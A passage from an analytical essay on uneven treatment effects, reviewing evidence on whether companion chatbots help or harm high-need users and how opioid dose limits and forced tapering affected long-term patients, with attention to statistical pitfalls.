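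Researchers can't identify the worst-affected tenth because they never observe individual effects. They can rank people by the subgroup effect that their traits predict and average over the lowest tenth. Kallus proves that the average effect among the people who are truly worst affected is at least as bad as this. Among the invented high-need users, the fifth with the worst predicted effects all belong to B, and their average effect is −0.15. The true average for the worst-affected fifth is lower, because the limits on FNA show that the product harms at least 7.5% of high-need users. The people harmed make up at least 37.5% of that fifth, so its average effect is −0.375 or lower.

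In the French data, public counselling lowered the chance of finding work, on average, for the worst-affected 56% of job seekers. Fewer than 56% may have been harmed individually, since a group can lose on average while many of its members are unaffected. When Kallus used only four traits (age, dropping out of high school, African origin and living in the Paris region), he found no significant harm. A study may therefore find no losers from a policy simply because the researchers recorded too few traits.

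### Small groups, many comparisons and rare harms

Trials usually enrol just enough people to detect an average effect. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* gives the example of a breast-cancer trial with 240 patients, which has an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect it was designed for but a 48% chance of detecting that the drug works only in patients with high-grade tumors. Raising the second figure to 80% would take 449 patients in each arm. A trial like this can easily miss a real difference between groups, and its result can then give what *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* calls "a false sense of consistency."

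The difference between the effects in A and B is large enough to detect easily. By the standard formula, a trial would need only about 90 high-need users in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting this difference of 0.40, compared with about 1,560 in each arm to detect their average gain of 0.05. Knowing which trait to look at is harder. If researchers test 20 unrelated traits that make no difference, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

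*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports that looked for differences in treatment effect among patients in 162 trials. It found credible and clinically important differences in 24 of the reports. Some reports used risk models, which predict each patient's chance of a bad outcome and compare the treatment's effect at low and high risk. Others used effect models, which search directly for traits that change the effect, typically testing 17 candidates. The review judged 87% of the differences claimed from risk models credible, against 32% of those from effect models. Its criteria favor risk models because they test a single score with strong prior support. Only 10 of the 41 effect models had been checked on outside data.

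Risk models work well when need determines the benefit, as with anticoagulants and stroke. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* notes that in large trials, the quarter of patients at highest risk often has 5 to 20 times as many bad outcomes as the quarter at lowest risk. But a risk model cannot separate A from B, because both have a 0.50 chance of doing well without the product. Telling them apart takes an effect model, which is less reliable.

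Even a well-measured difference between groups can depend on whether researchers express it in relative or absolute terms. In the invented trial, access cuts bad outcomes from 10% to 9% among low-need users and from 50% to 45% among high-need users. Risk falls by a tenth in both groups, so a test of relative risk would find no difference between them, but in absolute terms high-need users gain five times as much. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* recommends choosing the measure before looking at the data.

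Severe harms are often too rare for a trial to measure. *Who Benefits from Chronic Opioid Therapy?* cites a study of long-term opioid patients in which about six in 10,000 died of an overdose. To have an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that doubled this rate, a trial would need about 39,000 people in each arm. If researchers knew the death rates with and without the treatment, Kallus's formulas would put the fraction negatively affected (FNA) between 6 and 12 per 10,000. That range is narrow, so the main difficulty with rare harms is measuring the rates.

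Benefits and harms may also be different kinds of outcome. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (Wu, Jiang and Luo, 2025) describes a trial of Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis, with 1,690 patients. The drug lowered deaths within 28 days by 6 percentage points, from 31%, but raised serious bleeding by 1.5 points. An FNA based on survival does not count a patient who bled and lived. Researchers can report deaths and bleeds separately, but to decide whether the drug is worth taking, someone must still judge how bad a bleed is compared with a death. The weight of 1.5 for brain bleeds in Singer's formula is a judgment of this kind. The manufacturer withdrew Xigris in 2011 after a later trial did not show a survival benefit.

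A product can also help and harm the same person in ways that cancel out, and FNA then counts that person as unharmed. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates a treatment's direct effect from the effect it has by changing something else, and defines an FNA for each path. For example, a chatbot might comfort a lonely man directly but also lead him to see less of his friends. Even a randomized trial can't determine the FNA for each path exactly, and the same is true of the overall FNA.

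## Who gains and who is harmed by companion chatbots

Gill's evidence for the "vulnerability paradox", the overlap between the users who gain most from companion chatbots and those most harmed, includes a survey of men who used AI for romantic or sexual companionship. Over half of them scored above a standard threshold for risk of depression. Gill adds that high-need users are prominent among people who become dependent on a companion. Many users are clearly struggling, but they may have been before they started using chatbots. Neither finding shows that chatbots help or harm these users more than others.

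### Who turns to chatbots for company

Lonely people turn to chatbots more. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four Western countries up to four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part, 979 completed all four surveys, and 26% to 30% used chatbots socially at any given time. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company. People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey, or who scored lower on a broader measure of social connection, tended to use chatbots more four months later.

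Users of companion apps are often lonely. In 2024, Maples and colleagues published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) notes that 90% of these students were lonely, compared with 53% in comparable student populations.

Among people who already use chatbots, however, heavier use is a poor sign of loneliness. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and could explain about half of the variation in the users' loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency toward worry and low mood), social network size and problematic use helped to explain this variation, but the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness.

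The most attached users are not always the loneliest. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analyzed a survey of 467 American and British adults who used AI socially. Three-quarters of them named a general assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. The paper sorted these users into five profiles, based on how useful, rewarding, close and humanlike each person found the AI. The last two columns are averages on seven-point scales.

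| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness | Feeling of closeness and care from using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |

A person's profile accounted for 34% of the variation in closeness and care but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The profiles were based partly on answers about bonding with the AI, so some of the link with closeness is built in. Because people answered only once, it is unclear whether the bond eased their loneliness or less lonely people bond more easily.

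Many users never set out to find a companion. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analyzed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. About 10% of the posts described a relationship that developed unintentionally from practical use, while 6.5% described deliberately looking for one. Asking new users whether they want companionship would therefore miss some of those who later come to depend on it.

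### Relief in the moment, little change over weeks

Talking to a chatbot can ease loneliness for a while. De Freitas summarizes 2024 experiments, run with colleagues, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube or writing a journal. Over a week of daily use, each session brought relief, but the relief did not build up.

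Longer trials have mostly found no lasting improvement. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted daily with either another student or a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a brief journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to the University of British Columbia's statement *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

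The chatbot Sam's messages contained more empathy than the students' messages to each other. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that students felt less bad right after texting Sam but were as lonely as the journal writers after two weeks. Li's team suspects that people also need to give support, and the students offered Sam much less empathy than they offered one another. Human partners could also become friends, and a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details. In Fortune (2026), the researcher Epley explains the result differently, saying that a chatbot cannot make people feel known by someone.

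The trial may have been less favorable to the chatbot than everyday use would be. The human pairs had met briefly in person, and De Freitas notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Few of the students were severely lonely, so the trial provides little evidence about high-need users.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika, a commercial companion, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. After a week, the Replika group wanted company and support somewhat more than the word-game group (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale), but this difference disappeared by day 21.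 Replika was not especially habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it for at least a few days, compared with 62% for the word games.

Other trials are more favorable. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which college students who used a companion designed for well-being felt better and less lonely than students who did not get the app. The comparison group had no substitute activity, so some of the benefit could have come from doing anything daily. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial with 149 people, in which those who used general chatbots for emotional conversations became more attached to them but not more dependent on them, and grew to like spending time with other people more.

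These averages tell us little about the paradox, because gains for some people and losses for others could cancel out.

### Benefits for high-need users

Guingrich and Graziano also compared more and less vulnerable Replika users. They used loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental health conditions to divide the 78 people who had finished the trial in the Replika group into 31 vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable users. Everyone rated how helpful or harmful Replika had been for their social interactions and close relationships. The researchers measured how far each rating was from neutral, so a large benefit and a large harm scored the same. The vulnerable users did not report larger effects (*p* = 0.40).

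This is weak evidence against the paradox. With groups of 31 and 47, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.65 standard deviations, which is fairly large. The ratings also measure how people believed Replika had affected them, which may differ from its actual effects.

Wanting company made more difference than being vulnerable. The more people wanted someone to talk to at the start, the more humanlike they found Replika (a correlation of 0.40). The more humanlike they found it, the larger the effects they reported on their social lives (0.52), and these effects were mostly positive. Yet people who saw Replika as more humanlike did not score differently on a separate 18-question scale of social health. They may have overestimated the benefit, or the scale may have missed it.

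*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a larger benefit for people in distress. The study recruited 102 adults in Australia who had already used role-play companions, which are chatbots that take on the personality of a fictional or invented character. Participants chatted with the chatbots for a week and then stopped for a week. At the start, 57 participants had low levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety, 23 had high levels of all three, and 12 were mainly anxious. The other 10, called the "mild distress" group in the study, were lonely and anxious with moderate depression.

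During the week of chatting, depression scores fell in the group with high levels of all three problems and in the mild-distress group, but not in the healthy group. High-need users might have gained more, but people who score high on a depression questionnaire also tend to score lower the next time even if nothing has changed, because some were having an unusually bad week at first. Healthy users had few symptoms to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate these effects from any benefit of the chatbot. Deng and colleagues also excluded people with serious mental health conditions, who may have the most to gain or lose.

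The most dramatic reports of benefit come from users. In the Replika survey by Maples and colleagues, 30 of the 1,006 students wrote, without being asked directly, that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These 30 were more likely than other users to be depressed. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't know how many would have stopped having these thoughts without the app. A survey of users also misses anyone who died or quit the app feeling worse. The students used a chatbot based on GPT-3, which is now several generations old. De Freitas still argues that the finding deserves careful study rather than dismissal, which seems right when lives may be at stake.

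Pataranutaporn and colleagues also found more reports of benefit than harm in the Reddit community, with 25.4% of posts describing a clear overall benefit and 3.0% an overall harm. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to people was exhausting, and that talking to an AI left more energy for human friends. But the sample consisted of popular posts in a group that exists to support such relationships, and someone whose AI relationship had ended badly might not post there. The counts are also rough, since the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify the posts, and its classifications agreed only moderately with those from GPT-5-nano.

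### Harms to high-need users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, run by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral chatbot voice or a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Loneliness and socializing with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

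Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more, after adjustment for their initial scores. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socializing and 0.10 for dependence, and Guingrich and Graziano describe the effects as small. Participants chose how long to talk, so becoming lonelier may have led some of them to talk more. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day and the maximum was 28, so the trial is weak evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night.

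Some traits predicted worse outcomes. People who tended to become more attached to others were lonelier at the end than their starting scores would suggest (a coefficient of 0.11), as were people who avoided their own emotions (0.07). Those who had used companion chatbots before the trial became more dependent on ChatGPT (0.12). Fang and colleagues present these results as exploratory. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the results can't show whether people who attach strongly to others would have become lonelier in those four weeks without one.

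The trial offers better evidence about the design of chatbots. Among people who already showed more dependence, those who used the expressive voice ended up less dependent than those who typed (−0.13). Personal conversations also reduced dependence in this group (−0.08), but they reduced socializing among people who had socialized little to begin with (−0.04). A feature that helps high-need users in one way may therefore harm them in another. These results are less certain because Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, when the voice or topic might already have affected it. They also adjusted for time spent with ChatGPT, which the voices had increased, and this can reintroduce some of the bias that randomization prevents.

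Over longer periods, heavy use is associated with slightly worse outcomes. In Folk and Dunn's surveys, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to feel more isolated four months later. If the chatbots caused this, lonely people could enter the vicious circle that Stanford HAI warns about, in which loneliness leads to more use and more use leads to more loneliness. But the result depends on a single question about emotional isolation, and chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline on the broader and more stable measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn also urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

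Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively in the first survey tended to do so in the second. Those more engaged with chatbots in the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues conclude that chatbots may lower well-being by displacing human company.

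The estimated effect is tiny. A person whose engagement was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of reduced contact with people. Even this difference may not be caused by the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so some users may have lost touch with friends before turning to Character.AI. Intensive users were also less likely to return for the second survey, so the study may have missed people with unusually bad or good outcomes. Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout statistically, but the correction cannot account for differences they did not measure. They do not determine which users find extra support in a chatbot and which withdraw from other people.

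Deng and colleagues make the most direct claim that vulnerable users fare worse, writing that nearly 44% of them had lower and more volatile moods. But 44% is the share of all participants who belonged to one of the three vulnerable groups (45 of 102), not the share of vulnerable users who got worse. We would also expect lower moods in people chosen because they were depressed, lonely or anxious. The clearest decline was among the 12 anxious users, whose average mood fell between the first and sixth days (*p* = 0.024). Since the researchers tested several stretches of days in four groups, a result like this could easily arise by chance.

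The kind of character may matter too. Mood improved in every group when people talked to a mentor or supportive-friend character. With romantic companions, mood fell slightly in the group with high depression, loneliness and anxiety, but the change was not statistically significant. Risky content was most common among healthy users. Using automated screening and a manual check, the researchers flagged about 24% of healthy users' exchanges, mostly for violence and harassment, and at most 12% in any vulnerable group. A company that judged risk only by counting flagged messages would therefore pay most attention to healthy users.

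### Gains and losses in the same person

Even if high-need users as a group both gain and lose more than others, the gains and losses may fall on different individuals. Suppose a chatbot makes 40 of 100 lonely users less lonely and causes 40 to see less of their friends. These could be the same 40 people or two groups with no overlap. If the numbers were 60 and 60, at least 20 people would experience both. The effects in the studies so far are too small and uncertain to establish that any of the same people both gain and lose.

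Deng and colleagues come closest to tracking a gain and a loss in the same people. In the mild-distress group, which had only ten members, depression scores fell during the week of chatting and rose again the week after, which they interpret as a rebound. They report a *p*-value of 0.04 for the rise, but the test statistic given with it (*Z* = 1.05) corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.29, so the rise may well be due to chance. It could also mean that the chatbot helped and symptoms returned when the help ended. A rebound is a harm only if people end up worse off than they would have been without the chatbot.

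Some users describe both benefit and harm. Deng and colleagues interviewed 16 users of role-play companions. One felt relieved and comforted while chatting, but felt bad on realizing that they now preferred the character to people. Others said the comfort lasted and helped them manage stress. In the Reddit posts, 9.5% acknowledged emotional dependency, but this figure doesn't show how many of those writers also felt they had benefited.

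The vulnerability paradox is therefore a plausible hypothesis about chatbots that nobody has properly tested. There is good evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots more, and fair evidence that people who badly want company report stronger effects from them. The evidence that high-need users benefit more and are harmed more is weaker than the evidence for anticoagulants. The evidence of greater benefit comes mainly from uncontrolled studies and personal accounts, and the evidence of greater harm comes mainly from correlations.

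A proper test would randomly assign high-need and other users to have a companion chatbot or not, and follow them for months. It would have to measure time with friends and depression as well as loneliness, since a chatbot could improve one and worsen another. If half the participants were high-need users, and the chatbot's effect on them differed from its effect on the others by 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is 20 times as many people as finished Guingrich and Graziano's trial.

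## Dose limits and forced tapering in opioid prescribing

After 2016, many American patients on long-term opioids had their doses cut, sometimes against their wishes, as advice about dose became firm limits. Researchers have since followed hundreds of thousands of patients, so there is much better evidence for opioids than for chatbots about how a blanket restriction affects people who already rely on a product.

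### How advice became a limit

Opioids differ greatly in strength, so doctors convert each dose into morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the amount of oral morphine with about the same effect. A milligram of oxycodone counts as 1.5 MME, so a patient who takes four 15-milligram tablets a day is on 90 MME. If a patient takes two opioids, doctors add the totals. Researchers usually have only pharmacy records, so they estimate the daily dose by dividing the amount a patient collected by the number of days it should last.

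In March 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a voluntary guideline on chronic pain for primary care doctors. It advised them to take extra care at 50 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day and to avoid 90 or more unless they could justify it. CDC (2016) compared four studies of dose and overdose. Compared with the odds for patients on less than 20 MME, the odds of an overdose were 1.3 to 1.9 times as high at 20 to 49 MME, 1.9 to 4.6 times as high at 50 to 99, and 2.0 to 8.9 times as high at 100 or more.

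The risk rises with dose, but opioids don't suddenly become dangerous at any particular dose. In one study of veterans with chronic pain, half of those who died of an opioid overdose had been on 60 MME or less, so a ceiling of 90 would not have changed their prescriptions. *The impact of opioid prescribing guidelines on opioid dispensation* (Lim, Tope and colleagues, 2026) identified 27 guidelines from around the world, 25 of which set a firm threshold for reviewing or reducing treatment. Thresholds have varied between guidelines. Washington State chose 120 MME in 2007, while a Canadian guideline chose 200 in 2010 and its successor chose 90 in 2017.

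A dose limit is easier to enforce than a judgment about one patient. Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, describe health systems and states that adopted strict dose limits with few exceptions, regardless of a patient's risk. Dowell and colleagues add that some policies led to rapid tapers or sudden stops without the patient's cooperation, and that others covered people with cancer, whom CDC had explicitly excluded. Some doctors turned patients away. According to Kertesz, Varley and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol for research examination of individual suicides occurring in chronic pain*, doctors increasingly have to cut doses because pharmacies refuse to fill prescriptions, out of fear of liability or because of legal settlements over opioids.

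*Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy* (Fenton, Agnoli and colleagues, 2019) covers 100,031 insured patients on stable doses of at least 50 MME. The share whose dose was tapered by 15% or more rose from 10.5% in 2008 to 13.7% in 2015, then to 22.4% by 2017. Among patients on 300 MME or more, it reached 43.5%.

Many of these tapers were fast. CDC had suggested cutting doses by about 10% a week, or more slowly for people who had taken opioids for a long time. The 52-year-old woman with back pain, who takes 120 MME, would fall below 90 in three weeks at 10% a week and in three months at 10% a month. In almost a fifth of the tapers, the dose at some point fell faster than 40% a month, which would take her from 120 to less than 72 in a month.

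Hardly anyone knew what such cuts would do. In 2016 the CDC acknowledged concerns that patients would turn to heroin or go without pain relief, but it found only one study on whether this happened, and that study looked at a reformulated version of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone.

In 2019 Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, who wrote the guideline, published a warning against its misuse, *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing*. That year the US Food and Drug Administration also warned doctors against stopping patients' opioids suddenly.

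CDC replaced the guideline in 2022. Dowell and colleagues moved specific doses and durations from nearly all the main recommendations to the notes that follow. The new text advises doctors not to raise a dose to a level where the added relief is likely to be small compared with the added risk. It also separates advice about starting opioids from advice about patients who already take them, and warns against using the guideline to justify rapid tapering. The draft drew roughly 5,500 public comments, and some commenters objected that vaguer advice would leave doctors without practical help. This is a drawback, since a busy doctor can apply a limit of 90 MME more easily than a principle about diminishing returns.

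### Large harms in the first studies

In 2021 Agnoli and colleagues studied 113,618 patients who had taken at least 50 morphine milligram equivalents (MME) a day for a year. They compared patients whose doses then fell by at least 15% with patients whose doses did not. According to UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021), overdoses were 68% more frequent after tapering, and mental health crises, such as suicide attempts and emergency visits for depression, were twice as frequent. Psychiatric News (2021) gives the overdose rates as 9.3 events per 100 person-years with tapering and 5.5 without. The study's overdose count included emergency visits for alcohol intoxication and for drug withdrawal, which a dose cut can cause directly.

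In *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) expected to find that tapering made patients safer later, even if it was dangerous at first. For 19,377 of the tapered patients, they compared the period before the taper with the second year after it began. Because they compared each patient with themselves, lasting differences between people could not distort the result.

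The rate of overdose or withdrawal rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 100 person-years (adjusted rate ratio 1.57), and the rate of mental health crises rose from 3.0 to 4.4 (ratio 1.52). Excluding withdrawal and alcohol cases, overdoses rose by 40%. Patients who had started on 300 MME or more fared worst, with two and a half times as many mental health crises as before.

Overdose rates also varied with how far the taper had gone. Patients who had stopped opioids by the second year overdosed about as often as before the taper (a ratio of 0.86, a difference that could be due to chance). The rate nearly doubled in patients who were still on more than half of their old dose, including those who had returned to roughly the full amount. A failed taper may be especially dangerous because tolerance falls while the dose is low, which makes the old dose more likely to stop a person's breathing. But some of these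 patients may have returned to a high dose because they were already doing badly.

Oliva and Trafton (2023), in *Data and Design*, present their team's 2020 study of 1,394,102 patients who received opioids from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Over a period of up to two years, 2,887 patients died by overdose or suicide. The table compares the death rates of patients who had stopped opioids altogether and those who continued.

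| Time on opioids before stopping | Death rate relative to continuing |
|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 1.67 |
| 31 to 90 days | 2.80 |
| 91 to 400 days | 3.95 |
| More than 400 days | 6.77 |

Deaths rose in the months after patients started opioids and in the months after they stopped. Oliva and Trafton suggest watching patients closely for at least three months after they stop. If most of the danger falls in those months, that would explain why Fenton and colleagues saw no increase in overdoses among patients who had stopped, since their analysis leaves out the first year. Oliva and Trafton caution that they did not test whether stopping caused the deaths. They did not know why patients stopped, how fast they stopped, or whether the patient or the doctor made the decision.

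### The reason for the taper

A doctor may cut a patient's dose after noticing slurred speech, missing tablets or signs of addiction. Such a patient is already more likely to overdose, so a higher overdose rate among tapered patients may not be caused by the taper. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients misuse their opioids and have a 10% chance of an overdose in the next year, while the other 900 have a 1% chance. Suppose also that changing the dose does not affect anyone's risk. If doctors taper 60 of the first group and 90 of the second, the overdose rate would be 4.6% among tapered patients and 1.4% among the rest. Tapering would appear to triple the risk even though it had no effect.

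Psychiatric News reports that the tapered patients in the study by Agnoli and colleagues had higher rates of overdose, drug use disorder, depression and anxiety before their doses fell. Statistical adjustment can correct for problems that appear in the records, but doctors often don't record their suspicions.

Fenton and colleagues compared patients with themselves, which controls for lasting differences between patients but not for changes over time. Upheaval in a patient's life in March, for example, could lead to both a taper in April and an overdose a year later. Patients also entered the study only after a full year on a steady dose, and that year may have been unusually calm. As a partial check, the researchers added patients who had not tapered, and tapering was still associated with more overdoses and crises.

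Another problem is that pharmacy records reveal a taper only after a patient has collected several smaller prescriptions. If a patient dies of an overdose two weeks after the doctor decides on a taper, the records show no taper, and a careless analysis would count it as a death on a stable dose. Researchers call this immortal time bias, because patients must survive long enough to be counted as tapered. The National Academies' committee report *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025) warns that such errors can reverse the direction of a result.

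Larochelle and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with a target trial emulation, an observational study built to mimic a particular randomized trial. A real trial would randomly assign patients for whom a taper is a reasonable option to a stable dose, a taper or a sudden stop, and track outcomes from that day. The researchers selected patients with six months of steady use at 50 MME or more and excluded anyone whose records suggested addiction or misuse, because such patients need more than a smaller dose. This left 415,123 treatment episodes in 199,836 people.

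They then made three copies of each episode and assigned one to each strategy. A copy stayed in the analysis for as long as the patient's prescriptions were consistent with its strategy. If a patient's dose fell by 20% for two months, the copy in the stable group was dropped and the copy in the taper group remained. If the patient overdosed in the first month, when the prescriptions still fit every strategy, the overdose counted in all three groups. This kept any group from looking safer just because patients had to survive long enough to join it. Dropping copies can make the groups less comparable, for example if depressed patients taper more often, so the researchers gave more weight to the remaining copies that resembled the dropped ones.

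The harm they found was much smaller. Over 11 months, 0.96% of patients on a stable dose had an opioid overdose or a suicidal event, meaning an attempt or suicidal thoughts that a doctor had recorded. With tapering the figure was 1.10%. The difference of 0.15 percentage points, after rounding, was statistically significant and amounts to about one extra event for every 670 tapers. For a sudden stop the figure was 1.28%. The estimated increase over a stable dose was more than twice as large as for tapering, but it was not statistically significant. Fewer than 2% of the episodes ended in a sudden stop, so the estimate is very uncertain and is not evidence that stopping suddenly is safe.

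The result for tapering depended on the starting dose:

| Starting dose (MME a day) | Events on a stable dose | Events with tapering | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 89 | 0.69% | 0.62% | −0.07 |
| 90 to 199 | 1.02% | 1.23% | +0.21 |
| 200 or more | 1.25% | 1.64% | +0.39 |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. A 90 MME limit applies to exactly the patients in the lower two rows. These patients had more overdoses and suicidal events than patients on lower doses, as supporters of a limit would expect, but tapering widened that gap in the first year.

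Excluding patients with recorded misuse still leaves those whose misuse nobody recorded. Larochelle and colleagues also had only medical claims, so they missed anyone who died without reaching a doctor. *Report of Preliminary Results* (Krebs, Clothier and colleagues, 2025) counted deaths, using a similar method for 207,204 veterans on at least 20 MME a day. Reducing the dose by 15% to 49% made no difference to the death rate over a year (a hazard ratio of 1.01), while reducing it by half or more was associated with a 23% higher rate. The increase came entirely from patients whose records showed a dose of zero at some point. Patients with a large reduction who kept taking some opioids died at about the same rate as those whose dose had not fallen.

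A dose of zero in these records often doesn't mean a doctor ended the treatment. More than half of the patients who reached zero later collected opioids again, most within a month. Some patients with a zero dose may have been in hospital or too ill to visit a pharmacy, and illness rather than the lack of opioids could then explain their deaths. Krebs and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that seemingly small changes in definitions can alter them. After reviewing 31 studies of tapering, the National Academies committee decided not to run its own emulation because it doubted another one would settle the question.

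When a doctor retires or moves away, patients on long-term opioids may struggle to find another who will keep prescribing them. Because the departure is unrelated to any one patient's behavior, it provides a natural experiment that avoids confounding by the reason for a taper. Kertesz and colleagues cite a study of Medicare patients in which suicide attempts rose by 122% among long-term opioid patients after their prescriber left, compared with similar patients whose prescriber stayed. This is good evidence that confounding does not explain all the harm found in other studies. But patients whose doctor leaves also lose the rest of that doctor's care, so the opioids may account for only part of the rise.

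The effect probably differs between patients too. In a Canadian cohort described in *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, stopping opioids was associated with more overdoses, especially among people diagnosed with opioid use disorder. Tapering was associated with fewer overdoses among people with that diagnosis who had not recently received medication for the disorder.

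None of this research isolates forced tapering. *Does Opioid Tapering Reduce Long-Term Opioid-Related Harms*, by Dhillon, Gou and colleagues, reviews 15 observational studies, 14 of which relied on administrative data. Such data rarely show whether a patient agreed to a taper, so the results combine patients who asked for a lower dose with patients who objected to one. If willing patients do better, the average understates the harm of forced tapering. Larochelle and colleagues cite a review that found improvements in pain, function and quality of life after tapering. The evidence was of low quality, but it suggests that a taper can go well for some patients.

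### Patients new to high doses

The most favorable recent result for tapering comes from patients who had only just reached a high dose. Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, followed 12,866 members of the Kaiser Permanente health system in Southern California who had just completed their first six months on at least 50 MME a day. More than half began a taper within the next three months. Over the following year, 33 of the 7,372 patients who tapered had an overdose, compared with 42 of the 5,494 who did not. After adjustment, the overdose rate was 48% lower among those who tapered.

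This result need not contradict the other studies. The patients had spent less time on high doses, so their bodies and daily lives may have adjusted more easily. Half of those who tapered had been on 87 MME or less, and Larochelle and colleagues found no sign of harm in that range either. Kaiser also ran a large program to support safer prescribing, which Zhou and colleagues think helps explain the result.

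The estimate is uncertain because it is based on 75 overdoses. Some patients may have tapered because their pain was improving, which would make tapering look protective. Zhou and colleagues also measured each reduction from the patient's highest recent dose, so a patient whose dose rose for a few weeks and then returned to its usual level could count as having tapered. About 30% of the patients were new to sustained high doses but had already taken opioids continuously for a year or more, at lower doses or with shorter periods at high ones.

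### Not starting and taking away

The case for a restrictive policy is strong for people who don't yet take opioids. In the first six months, opioids reduce chronic pain and improve function slightly more than a placebo does, and Dowell and colleagues found that the relief weakens between months three and six. The best long-term comparison with other drugs is the SPACE trial, which Krebs and colleagues published in 2018. They randomly assigned 240 veterans with chronic back pain or arthritis of the hip or knee to opioids or to other painkillers, such as acetaminophen and anti-inflammatory drugs. After a year, the two groups functioned equally well in daily life, but the opioid group was in slightly more pain and had about twice as many side effects.

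Some of those veterans may still have done better on opioids than on anything else. But a new patient loses little by trying the other drugs first, since an opioid is still an option if those fail. CDC also notes that patients who get no meaningful relief from opioids in the first month are unlikely to get it later, which gives doctors a reason to stop the opioid early, before dependence sets in.

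The National Academies committee's own emulations, which studied veterans starting opioids or increasing their dose, also support caution. Veterans were more likely to die if they started on a higher rather than a lower dose, or if their dose rose rather than stayed the same. Those who started opioids had a higher risk of suicide than those who started other painkillers.

Limits may also protect people who are not patients by reducing diversion. Dowell and colleagues report that the number of Americans misusing prescription opioids fell from 12.5 million in 2015 to 9.7 million in 2019, and the number addicted to them fell from 2.0 million to 1.4 million. Prescribing fell over the same period, but other changes could have contributed to these declines.

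Almost none of the evidence for dose limits applies to a patient who has taken 120 MME a day for years. The SPACE trial excluded patients who were already on long-term opioids. Studies of dose and overdose compare people on different doses, but a patient whose doctor cuts her dose from 120 MME to 40 is not in the same position as someone who has always taken 40. She may go through withdrawal, or buy pills or heroin to make up the difference. Her old dose is also more dangerous if she returns to it after her tolerance has fallen. Cutting existing doses creates these risks, which doctors can avoid by not starting new patients on high doses.

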